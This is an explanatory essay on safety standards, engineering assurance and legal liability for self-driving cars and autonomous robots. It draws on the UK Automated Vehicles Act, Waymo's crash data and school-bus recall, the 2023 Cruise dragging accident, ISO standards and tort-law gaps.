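British ministers decide which self-driving cars may use the roads, so they have to set a safety standard before anyone is hurt. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires them to publish a Statement of Safety Principles. Ministers must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that the roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. The "careful and competent" standard is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the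 Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

The Law Commissions of England and Scotland put forward three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The government's draft statement, published on 17 June in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), adopts the first as a minimum. The department considers this a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are skilled but careless, and people who are drunk or distracted.

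Some respondents wanted a higher standard, arguing that machines can do better than people. The department replied that nobody had defined one. A higher standard could also go beyond a planned United Nations regulation that uses almost the same wording, and delay cars that would save lives.

It also declined to set a numerical target, such as a percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Self-driving cars do not yet operate at scale in Britain, so companies could not gather enough miles to prove they had met such a target, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. The draft instead contains ten principles about behaviour, including obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, responding to the emergency services and staying within the limits of the design. One principle requires vehicles to avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to a particular group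 of road users, which addresses Koopman and Widen's worry about averages.

Describing behaviour makes the standard testable, though it is still vague. The Dutch vehicle authority is more specific about automated lane-keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. The British department also assumes that safety will improve if vehicles behave like careful drivers during assessment. That is plausible, but a car could satisfy all ten principles in testing and still misread one school bus in a thousand. Ministers will have to report every year on how authorised vehicles perform, and the department says they could use the same principles to judge a collision and decide on sanctions.

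The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the government does not seem to have published a final version by late 2026. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full regulatory framework to be ready by late 2027.

### The Hand formula and the waiting car

None of these standards specifies how much trouble a careful driver or engineer should take. The best-known attempt at an answer is the Learned Hand formula, on which Htin builds. It requires any precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours when it broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Hand decided that the owner should have had someone aboard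 during working hours, because the harbour was so busy that a barge might well come adrift.

The formula is easy to apply to a single driving decision. Suppose a car has to wait another thirty seconds for a school bus. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the wait costs about 17 cents. If a court values a child's life at $10 million, the car should wait whenever the chance of killing a child by driving on is greater than one in 60 million. Any realistic estimate of that chance is higher, so driving on is careless.

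This test is much harder to apply to the engineers. Suppose a $2 million fix would prevent the fleet from passing 30 stopped buses over its useful life, and a child's death is counted as a $10 million loss. If one pass in 100 killed a child, the expected loss would be $3 million, and leaving the fault alone would be negligent. If one in 1,000 did, the expected loss would be $300,000, and leaving it alone would be reasonable. Nobody knows the true rate. Even if all 30 passes ended without a collision, the chance of a collision could still be as high as about 10% per pass.

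Precautions are harder to assess for learned software than for a guard rail, which has a price and a known effect. To make a neural network behave better around buses, engineers have to change its training and then find out what else has changed. The new version may stop correctly for buses but also brake for parked ones, causing other drivers to hit it from behind. Those new injuries are part of the burden of the precaution. After an accident, someone can nearly always name a cheap training example that would have prevented it. But the engineers would have had to pick that example out of millions beforehand, and a jury that ignores this will find negligence in nearly every case.

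This is a good argument for the attributed duty. A court that judges the car's driving can ask whether thirty seconds was too long to wait, without estimating the cost of a retraining programme. For school buses, the court hardly needs the formula, since legislators already require drivers to stop.

### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is now strong, although much of it comes from Waymo. The latest peer-reviewed comparison of crash rates appears to be Waymo's own study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, Traffic Injury Prevention, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025, and takes its human baseline from police crash reports and state estimates of how far people drive.

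Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human baseline. They had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises another comparison, in which Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re looked at liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers in general, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which often have automatic braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Liability claims reflect care more closely than raw crash counts do, because people generally claim against whoever they think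 was at fault.

The best outside check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body. It found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and periods, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The Waymo figure comes from 64 crashes over nearly 50 million miles, so the true reduction in the crash rate could be between about 60% and 76%, allowing only for chance.

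Waymo has since released figures for more than 220 million miles, up to March 2026, which CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 45 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human baseline predicts, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 48. If the baseline is right, the 95% interval for the 94% reduction runs from about 82% to 99%.

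| Comparison | Miles | Human baseline | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues (Waymo) | 56.7 million | Police reports and state mileage | 85% fewer serious-injury crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Liability claims | 92% fewer bodily-injury claims |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Nearly 50 million | Police-reportable crashes, same cities and periods | 68% fewer crashes |
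| Waymo's update | Over 220 million | Drivers in the same areas | 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries |

These studies measure different things, so their percentages should not match exactly. The institute counted minor crashes that the serious-injury figures exclude, and it had to decide which of them the police would have recorded. That may be why its result ranges from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting could explain the San Francisco figure. Deaths are still too rare to compare with confidence. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so even 220 million miles would produce only two or three at that rate.

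The results also provide little evidence about other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the regulator, but it compares only the mix of crash types, so it cannot show how often each company's cars crash.

For the duty of care, the main limitation is that the human baseline includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than this group, which easily passes Diamantis's test while human drivers still cover most of the miles. The cars are probably also safer than a careful and competent driver, who would have to avoid more than four in five of the average driver's injury crashes to match them. But that is an inference about their driving as a whole, and they could still be worse at particular tasks.

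### Passing stopped school buses

The crash statistics leave out cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December 2025, the company's cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

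The violations continued after Waymo's software update of 17 November 2025. The Austin school district reported five more that month after Waymo said it had made updates, according to Axios, and asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined to suspend the service. By early January the district knew of 20 cases that school year, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). The remote worker gave the wrong answer on East Oltorf Street on 12 January. Two days later another Waymo passed a bus on a route for children with special needs, which the NTSB is also investigating. The agency added another case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

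On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished the update, so the problem continued after the fix. The update may still have made a difference, because people may have been watching more closely by then, and at least one later case involved a remote worker's error. Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice the violation and pursue it, and schools are closed for much of the summer. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* estimates that the NTSB's final report will take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

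Waymo has defended itself partly by pointing to averages. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said in January that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). When Waymo announced the recall, it cited its good record with pedestrians but admitted that its behaviour around buses "should be better".

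Peña may well be right about human drivers. On East Oltorf Street, four other vehicles passed the bus while the Waymo was stopped, and a fifth followed the Waymo past it. But if ordinary drivers are this bad, doing better than them is a weak defence, because a careful driver stops for a school bus and stays stopped.

### Whether a good average excuses a careless act

Suppose one of these cars stops for a bus, sets off too early and breaks a child's leg. Under Diamantis's rule, Waymo would owe the child nothing, because its cars injure people much less often than the combined rate. Widen and Koopman would make Waymo pay, because an attentive driver would have waited. Abbott would too, because under his scheme a good safety record only entitles the company to be judged on negligence, and the car's act was negligent. In Britain, ministers could treat the act as a breach of the principle about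 obeying traffic law, however safe the fleet is on average.

The best case for Diamantis's answer is that courts judge people by single occasions because they have no better measure. At four injuries per million miles, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would injure a person about once every 19 years, so a court cannot measure how safe she is and has to look at what she did on the day. A court can measure safety directly for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week, and it seems perverse to ignore a good measurement in favour of a rough substitute.

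Judging each crash separately also ignores the accidents that robotaxis prevent. Suppose that human drivers would injure 100 people in a year and robotaxis would injure 15, five of them in ways that an attentive person would have avoided. The company pays damages for those five and gets no credit for the 85 injuries it prevented. If that liability led the company to delay its service by a year, a rule meant to protect people would result in 85 more injuries.

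The opposing case begins with the child's complaint that the car drove at her when it should have waited. The fact that other people are safer does not answer that complaint. Nobody would accept such a defence from a surgeon who left a swab inside a patient, even a surgeon with the best record in the hospital. *Just Strict Liability* makes the point in terms of relationships, arguing that a machine can seem "reasonable and nonnegligent in the aggregate" and still wrong the person it injures. The article calls for strict liability, which goes further than the attributed duty, but its objection to averages does not depend on that.

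Judging cars by their average safety also gives a company little reason to repair a fault. Once its cars are well under the combined rate, it could leave the bus problem unrepaired indefinitely without owing anyone compensation. Diamantis can reply that the combined rate will fall as machines improve, but it will fall slowly while humans drive most of the miles. Meanwhile, the children at the bus stop would bear a risk so that passengers elsewhere could have a safer ride. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that decisions about whether a vehicle is safe enough should consider ethical, legal and regulatory concerns like this one as well as the overall level of risk.

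The argument about delay is the strongest on Diamantis's side, but it is much weaker against negligence than against the strict liability that Abbott feared. In the example, the robotaxi company pays for five injuries. Human drivers would have caused 100, and if half of those were due to carelessness, the drivers and their insurers would have paid for 50. A safer company therefore keeps a large financial advantage even when it pays for each careless act, and five claims are unlikely to stop it from launching.

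So although a good average safety record strongly supports allowing the cars on the road, it is a poor reason to deny the child compensation. The record is a more persuasive defense when engineers face a real trade-off, for example if any change that prevented one rare mistake would cause two others. No public evidence suggests that Waymo faced such a trade-off with the school buses. The law was clear, Waymo knew of the fault, and the district had proposed a precaution that needed no new software. Waymo could have kept the cars away from schools for an hour or two each school day while its engineers worked on the fix. It would have lost some fares and annoyed some passengers.

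## How engineers turn the duty into requirements

After a crash, a court can ask whether a car drove as carefully as a competent person would, but engineers cannot program or test an instruction as vague as "drive carefully." They have to break the duty down, one hazard at a time, into requirements precise enough to test. One example is a person lying on the ground near a driverless vehicle, a hazard that is easy to describe but hard to handle.

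### One hazard, from analysis to safety case

Suppose a company plans to run driverless delivery vans that stop at the kerb, wait for customers to collect their parcels and set off again. Its engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they ask how each thing the van does could hurt someone. When the van sets off, for example, a person who has slipped on ice might be lying in front of a wheel, or a child might be reaching underneath for a ball. Under ISO 26262, an international safety standard for road vehicles, the engineers rate such a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could avert the harm. This situation is rare, but it could be fatal, and there is no driver to stop the van if someone on the pavement shouts.

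Next they write requirements. One might be that the van must not set off unless its sensors have confirmed within the last half second that nobody is lying under it or within a metre of it. Another might be that if the van hits something it cannot identify, it must stay still until a person has checked the scene.

The engineers then choose design measures to meet the requirements. The roof sensors do not cover the ground beside the wheels, so the engineers add cameras near the bumpers. They also program the software to keep a record of anyone detected nearby, and to stop the van from setting off if that person disappears from view without having walked away.

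To test the design, the engineers place dummies around the van in 3,000 trials, varying the clothing, posture, light and weather. If the van stays still every time, they can be 95% confident that it would overlook fewer than one person in 1,000. If the fleet sets off 10 million times a year, and someone is lying nearby once in every 5 million departures, the vans will encounter two such people a year and drive at one of them less than once in 500 years. That estimate depends on how well the dummies represent the people the vans will encounter. If none of them resembled a man curled up under a foil blanket, the trials provide little evidence that the van would detect him.

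Finally, the engineers assemble a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that the van is acceptably safe when it sets off from a kerb in a particular city. Narrower claims about sensors, software and staff support it, and test results or analyses support those. The safety case should list its assumptions, such as the figure of one person in 5 million departures. The company can then check these assumptions against experience and stop the vans if an important one is wrong.

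### How much precaution is enough

The engineers could always add another camera, so they need a rule for when to stop. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else the work may affect, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety engineers call this reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case under earlier mining legislation about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said the mine's owner could leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it required were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

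This rule resembles the Learned Hand formula for reasonable care, but it favours safety more. Suppose better cameras would cost £300,000 across the fleet and prevent harm worth £200,000. Under the Hand formula, the company could leave them out because they cost more than the harm they prevent. Under the British rule, it would probably have to fit them, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. If the cameras prevented only £10,000 of harm, the company could leave them out under either rule. No statute fixes the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so engineers and regulators argue about the cases in between.

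The British duty also applies before anyone is hurt. Prosecutors can charge an employer for exposing people to a risk. Unlike the defendant in a negligence claim, the employer then has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

American regulators instead look for an "absence of unreasonable risk". In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) find that the two rules are more alike than they appear. In practice, regulators under either rule ask whether the company could have reduced a particular risk further, and pay less attention to the overall rate of harm.

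### The Cruise accident of October 2023

A driverless car faced almost exactly this hazard in San Francisco at 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023. The most detailed public account comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both with a state regulator.

A woman crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal walked through the lane of an empty Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The driver fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived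 with severe injuries.

Exponent found no failed part and no software fault that could have contributed. Just before the impact, the relevant lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. If it had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. For this side impact, Cruise's engineers had programmed the car to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but it moved because an error in its map put the edge of the lane in the wrong place.

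A camera on the left side had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. Her body resisted the car's movement, which made one wheel turn differently from the others. The car stopped after six metres only because a routine check treated this difference as a problem with the vehicle. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

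It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent concludes in its summary that the car might not have been able to, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points to a calculation in the same report that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented contact. She landed about 6.6 metres ahead of the car, which was travelling at 18.4 miles an hour. Hard braking at 0.8 g would have stopped it in about 4.3 metres, leaving roughly a quarter of a second to detect her and apply the brakes, which is faster than any human driver reacts.

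Koopman thinks a careful driver would have been in a better position to begin with. The Cruise car had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other necessary care when approaching someone in a crosswalk. The dragging is easier to judge by the reasonable driver test, because Exponent itself accepts that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

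### Pulling over as a programmed safe state

The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. The name is misleading because, as Koopman observes, the SAE definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. Leaving the traffic lane makes another car less likely to hit the stopped vehicle, but it does not protect a person underneath it.

Cruise's design also relied on the software's assessment of the collision to choose the safe state. That assessment was least reliable just after an impact, when the person might be too close for the sensors to detect. A more cautious design would have kept the car still because of this uncertainty. Koopman recommends that a car locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone under it, before it moves at all.

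Cruise had remote staff who could have helped, but the car was already pulling over when they connected, within five seconds of the impact. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation would have prevented the dragging. A safety driver in the car might also have prevented it. A bystander called the emergency services, and neither Cruise nor its contractors seem to have done so.

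Koopman suspects that Cruise designed its cars to move quickly because people had criticised them for blocking streets. That criticism was reasonable, as the stalled Waymos in the 2025 power cut showed again. But blocking one lane for a minute usually costs little. If it delays 20 people whose time is worth $20 an hour, it costs about $7. If dragging someone would cause $1 million of harm, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance that someone is under the car exceeds about one in 150,000. The chance is surely higher than that once a car has hit an unidentified object in a city street.

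Always staying still would be a poor rule. Koopman and Widen describe a car that abandons a left turn and stops in front of an oncoming vehicle, which then hits it. A car on a railway crossing should normally keep moving. Engineers therefore need different safe states for different situations, and an order of priority for when they conflict. After a collision, it makes sense to check for people before clearing the lane.

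### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise met the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the federal regulator NHTSA and city officials that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's representatives meant to play a video of the whole accident rather than describe it. Poor internet connections disrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in the meetings with the DMV and NHTSA. Journalists saw a shorter video that left out the dragging, as did Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA.

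The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. One reason it gave, as Cruise acknowledges, was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

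Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had set out to mislead them. That conclusion deserves some caution because the firm interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also notes that the firm's clients included GM and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

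Cruise's silence about the dragging mattered for safety because every car in its fleet could respond to a collision in the same way. Cruise kept its cars on the road after the accident, and its chief executive justified this by calling the event extremely rare. If regulators had known on 3 October about the dragging, they could have challenged that decision three weeks before the suspension. A company that runs unsupervised machines usually learns of their mistakes first, so its duty of care ought to include reporting those mistakes to whoever can order it to stop.

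### What the standards cover

Since nothing in the Cruise car had broken, a company could have designed every component to ISO 26262 and still had this accident. That standard covers harm from malfunctions. Engineers use others for the rest:

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a software bug | Harm from a system that works as its engineers designed it |
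| ISO 21448 | Harm without a malfunction, for example because sensors have limits or the design did not allow for a situation | Malfunctions and deliberate attacks |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product as a whole, including maintenance and the people around it | Any fixed pass mark, test method or choice of technology |

ISO 21448 best fits the dragging, which arose from poor sensing near the bumper and a rule about side impacts that did not allow for the sensing error. When Burton and colleagues wrote in 2019, work on this approach still focused on driver assistance, but the standard's 2022 edition also covers cars that drive themselves. UL 4600 adds an overall check, in which an assessor might ask what evidence supports the claim that the car never moves with a person beneath it, and find none.

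American regulators do not require carmakers to follow any of the three standards. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) urged Congress to change this, arguing that other industries with life-critical computers, such as aviation, became safe by following their own standards. He has a stake as the main author of UL 4600, but his argument does not depend on that particular standard. The three standards mostly require a company to analyse its hazards and justify its answers to them, and leave the choice of technology to its engineers, so the companies' objection that standards stifle innovation is unconvincing here.

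Following a standard is good evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that an entire industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

### The semantic gap

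Cruise's engineers presumably intended the car to pull over only when doing so was safe, but they specified that it should pull over after certain kinds of impact. Burton and colleagues use the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what designers intend and what they explicitly specify, and trace it to three causes.

The first is the complexity of the world the machine works in. Nobody can list every way a person might end up lying beside a van. Some Cruise employees called the sequence of events in San Francisco an "insane hypothetical", even though it had just happened.

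The second cause is the machine's complexity. Engineers may write "do not set off if a person is lying nearby", but the van's software has to infer from sensor data whether something is a person, and its sensors may be dirty or blocked. With machine learning, engineers can show the software thousands of examples instead of defining a person, but they then have to demonstrate that it learned what they meant, which can be just as hard as writing the definition.

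The third cause is that machines now make decisions that people used to make. A delivery company does not have to tell a human driver to look under the van after a bump, because anyone fit to drive would do so. When software takes over, engineers have to specify, or the software has to learn, everything that employers used to leave to common sense, including judgments about law and ethics.

Engineers can reduce the gap by limiting the operational design domain, for instance to streets they have mapped in detail. They can also confine machine learning to narrow tasks and check its results with a second, independent kind of sensor. Burton and colleagues point out that limiting the domain makes the machine less useful and duplicating its functions makes it more expensive. A company under pressure to grow will be tempted to give up both protections.

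### Reliability without a driver

When a sensor fails in an ordinary car with driver assistance, the driver can switch the system off and keep driving. A driverless car has to detect the failure itself and still reach a safe place. Burton and colleagues conclude that its components must therefore be more reliable, and that its designers have to specify what it should do in every situation, including when it cannot reach a completely safe state.

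Parts can need to be much more reliable when no driver is there to step in. Suppose a company will tolerate one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of driving, and a car has 100 parts that could each cause one. If a driver copes with 99 failures out of 100, each part may fail once in 10 million hours. Without the driver, each part may fail only once in a billion hours, so it must be 100 times as reliable. The gap is smaller if the driver has stopped paying attention, because such a driver will not catch 99 failures in 100.

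Few parts are reliable enough on their own, so engineers duplicate them. If two computers each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing during a trip, the chance that both fail is one in 10 billion, if the failures are independent. Often they are not. For example, a faulty update can disable both computers at once, and can do so in every car in the fleet.

### Three hundred million miles

It would be simpler to skip these arguments and drive the cars until their safety is obvious, but for deaths this takes too long. If a car's true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, a company needs enough miles without a death to bring that chance down to 5%:

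n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 / λ

Koopman puts the American average at about one death per 100 million miles. To show that its cars were safer than that, a company would need to drive them about 300 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. If one person died, the company would need about 474 million miles. In Britain, where Koopman and Widen give a rate of one death per 192 million miles, it would need about 575 million miles without a death.

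Even Waymo's 220 million miles fall short of the American figure, and Waymo changed its software many times over that distance. The calculation strictly applies only to one version of the software on one mix of roads. Each change makes the earlier miles weaker evidence, although a small fix to the windscreen wipers matters less than a new way of predicting what pedestrians will do.

Companies can learn much sooner from more frequent events, such as minor injuries. Driving 3 million miles without such an event is enough to show that its rate is below one per million miles. Koopman and Widen doubt that such figures can predict deaths accurately, because a bad update or a citywide power cut could cause a cluster of severe crashes that no one would expect from a record of small collisions. Before launch, a company has to rely mainly on its analysis, tests and the quality of its engineering, which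 is why the safety case is so important.

### Several criteria instead of one figure

Koopman and Widen argue that a comparison of total harm with human drivers should be only one of six conditions for calling an automated vehicle acceptably safe:

- It causes less harm overall than human drivers in comparable vehicles and conditions.
- It does not shift risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.
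- It almost never drives in a way that would be negligent in a person, and it copes well with other people's mistakes.
- Its makers follow the industry's safety standards.
- Each of its behaviours, taken separately, meets the regulators' tests for acceptable risk.
- Its makers deal with ethical concerns such as openness and accountability, and do not use human operators to absorb the blame.

Koopman and Widen argue, in part, that the overall comparison between software and human drivers is easy to get wrong. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest, so a company can make its software look better by choosing safer roads. New safety equipment can also hide poor driving by the software. Suppose people in older cars have 10 crashes per million miles, people in new cars with automatic braking have 6, and software driving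 the same new cars has 8. The software looks 20% safer than people in older cars, but switching it on raises the new car's crash rate by a third. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis which estimated that early users of one automated driving feature had a crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off.

They also argue that people would reject some outcomes even if total deaths fell. They imagine that automated cars halve road deaths, but that every person the cars kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. They doubt that the public would accept this, and they seem right, because such a regular pattern would point to a fault that someone could repair.

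More conditions also mean more reasons to delay a machine that would save lives, and the conditions can conflict. A car that brakes for every possible hazard may be blameless and still get hit from behind twice as often as other cars. A single figure gives outsiders something definite to check, but if it measures deaths, they can't check it until the cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles. An assessor can examine test results, traffic violations and conformity with standards from the start. The first five conditions would work as launch requirements, but the sixth is too vague, except where regulators turn it into specific rules, such as a duty to report every injury in full.

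### Robots away from the road

For other machines, the European Union's Machinery Regulation provides for supervision as needed. It is due to apply from 20 January 2027 and covers "autonomous mobile machinery", which can carry out its essential safety functions in its working area without an operator's constant involvement. It excludes robotaxis but would probably cover a hospital's linen robot. Such machines will generally need a supervisory function that lets a person monitor them remotely from time to time. The function must give the supervisor an accurate view of what the machine is doing and alert them when a present or impending danger requires intervention. The supervisor may use it only to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the area, directly or through a device. The machine must not run when the function is off.

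These rules would have prohibited a design in which nobody can reach a machine while it works. They do not limit how many machines one person may supervise, and they would not have helped the patient whom the linen robot classified as part of the floor, because its software detected no problem to report. The Regulation addresses that case separately by requiring such a machine either to work in a protected zone or to be able to detect people and obstacles around it.

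British regulators have similar concerns. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop about inspection robots with six regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for workplace safety, nuclear power and aviation. Participants wanted companies to start the safety case early, while design changes are still cheap, and to show that they had compared several designs under the rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They wanted proof that operators can intervene when necessary, but also safety mechanisms that account for times when nobody is watching. They also expected companies to show through tests that a robot's safety system is independent of its AI.

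One robot discussed there inspects rooms containing radioactive material. A separate program checks whether the robot is following its safety rules and takes corrective action if it is not. Engineers can verify this program mathematically because it is much simpler than the robot's navigation software. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for a robotic arm that captures space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, such as where the arm may grip and how hard, and used monitors to check them while the arm was working. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose. Trials on a physical model also exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

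Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues still regard the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. A monitor can check only what engineers have thought to measure, and it may react late. The wheel check that cut short the dragging in San Francisco worked without recognising a person, but it triggered only after the car had been moving for four seconds.

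## Who must pay when an unsupervised machine injures someone

Even a machine with a good safety case will sometimes hurt someone. Whether the victim is compensated can then depend on whether a person or a machine was doing the work, even though her injury is the same either way. If she cannot recover compensation from anyone, there is a liability gap. Burton and colleagues argue that English law leaves such a gap when companies replace employees with autonomous machines, and that other common-law countries have the same problem.

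### One broken hip, caused twice

Suppose a supermarket employee driving a floor-cleaning machine swings round the end of an aisle without looking, hits a customer crouching at a low shelf and breaks her hip. Her losses come to £80,000. She has a simple claim, because the driver owed her a duty of care and breached it. The supermarket is vicariously liable because he was its employee and was doing his job, so she does not have to show that the supermarket itself did anything wrong.

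A year later the supermarket replaces him with a self-driving machine. Nobody watches it, and it alerts the duty manager only when it gets stuck. After an online software update, it starts to mistake crouching people for shelving. It takes the same corner just as badly as he did and breaks a second customer's hip. But a machine has no legal personality, so it cannot commit a tort (a civil wrong, such as negligence). Nobody on the shop floor has committed one either, so the supermarket has nothing to be vicariously liable for.

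The second customer can still sue the supermarket for its own negligence, such as choosing an unsuitable machine or failing to monitor it. Burton and colleagues think a company that followed the manufacturer's guidance will rarely be negligent.

She could also sue the manufacturer. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. She would have to prove that the machine was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, and most shoppers expect a floor cleaner not to hit them. But the fault came with the software update, and the Act probably does not cover software unless it comes in a physical form, such as on a disc. A manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product, or if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although courts apply the second defence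 narrowly.

If she sues the manufacturer in negligence instead, she has to prove that its engineers were careless, perhaps in how they tested the update. That takes expert witnesses and money. Even if the manufacturer knew about the risk, it may have been entitled to run it if the machine was useful and as safe as it could be at reasonable cost. If all these claims fail, she bears the £80,000 herself.

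The first customer would have received nothing if the driver had been careful and she had stepped back into his path. The gap is also narrower when a machine only advises, because the person who follows bad advice may be at fault. But a doctor who reasonably relies on software is not negligent, even if a colleague would have been negligent for giving the same advice.

### Tech neutrality

Burton and colleagues want tort law to be "tech neutral", meaning that it should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that is as risky to other people as the method it replaces. Suppose a supermarket chain's human cleaners carelessly injure two customers a year, at £80,000 each. Machines would be cheaper to run but would injure three, through driving that would be careless in a person. If nobody can prove that the chain itself was negligent, its yearly costs look like this:

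| | Running costs | Damages now | Total now | Total if the chain answers for the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cleaners | £300,000 | £160,000 | £460,000 | £460,000 |
| Machines | £250,000 | £0 | £250,000 | £490,000 |

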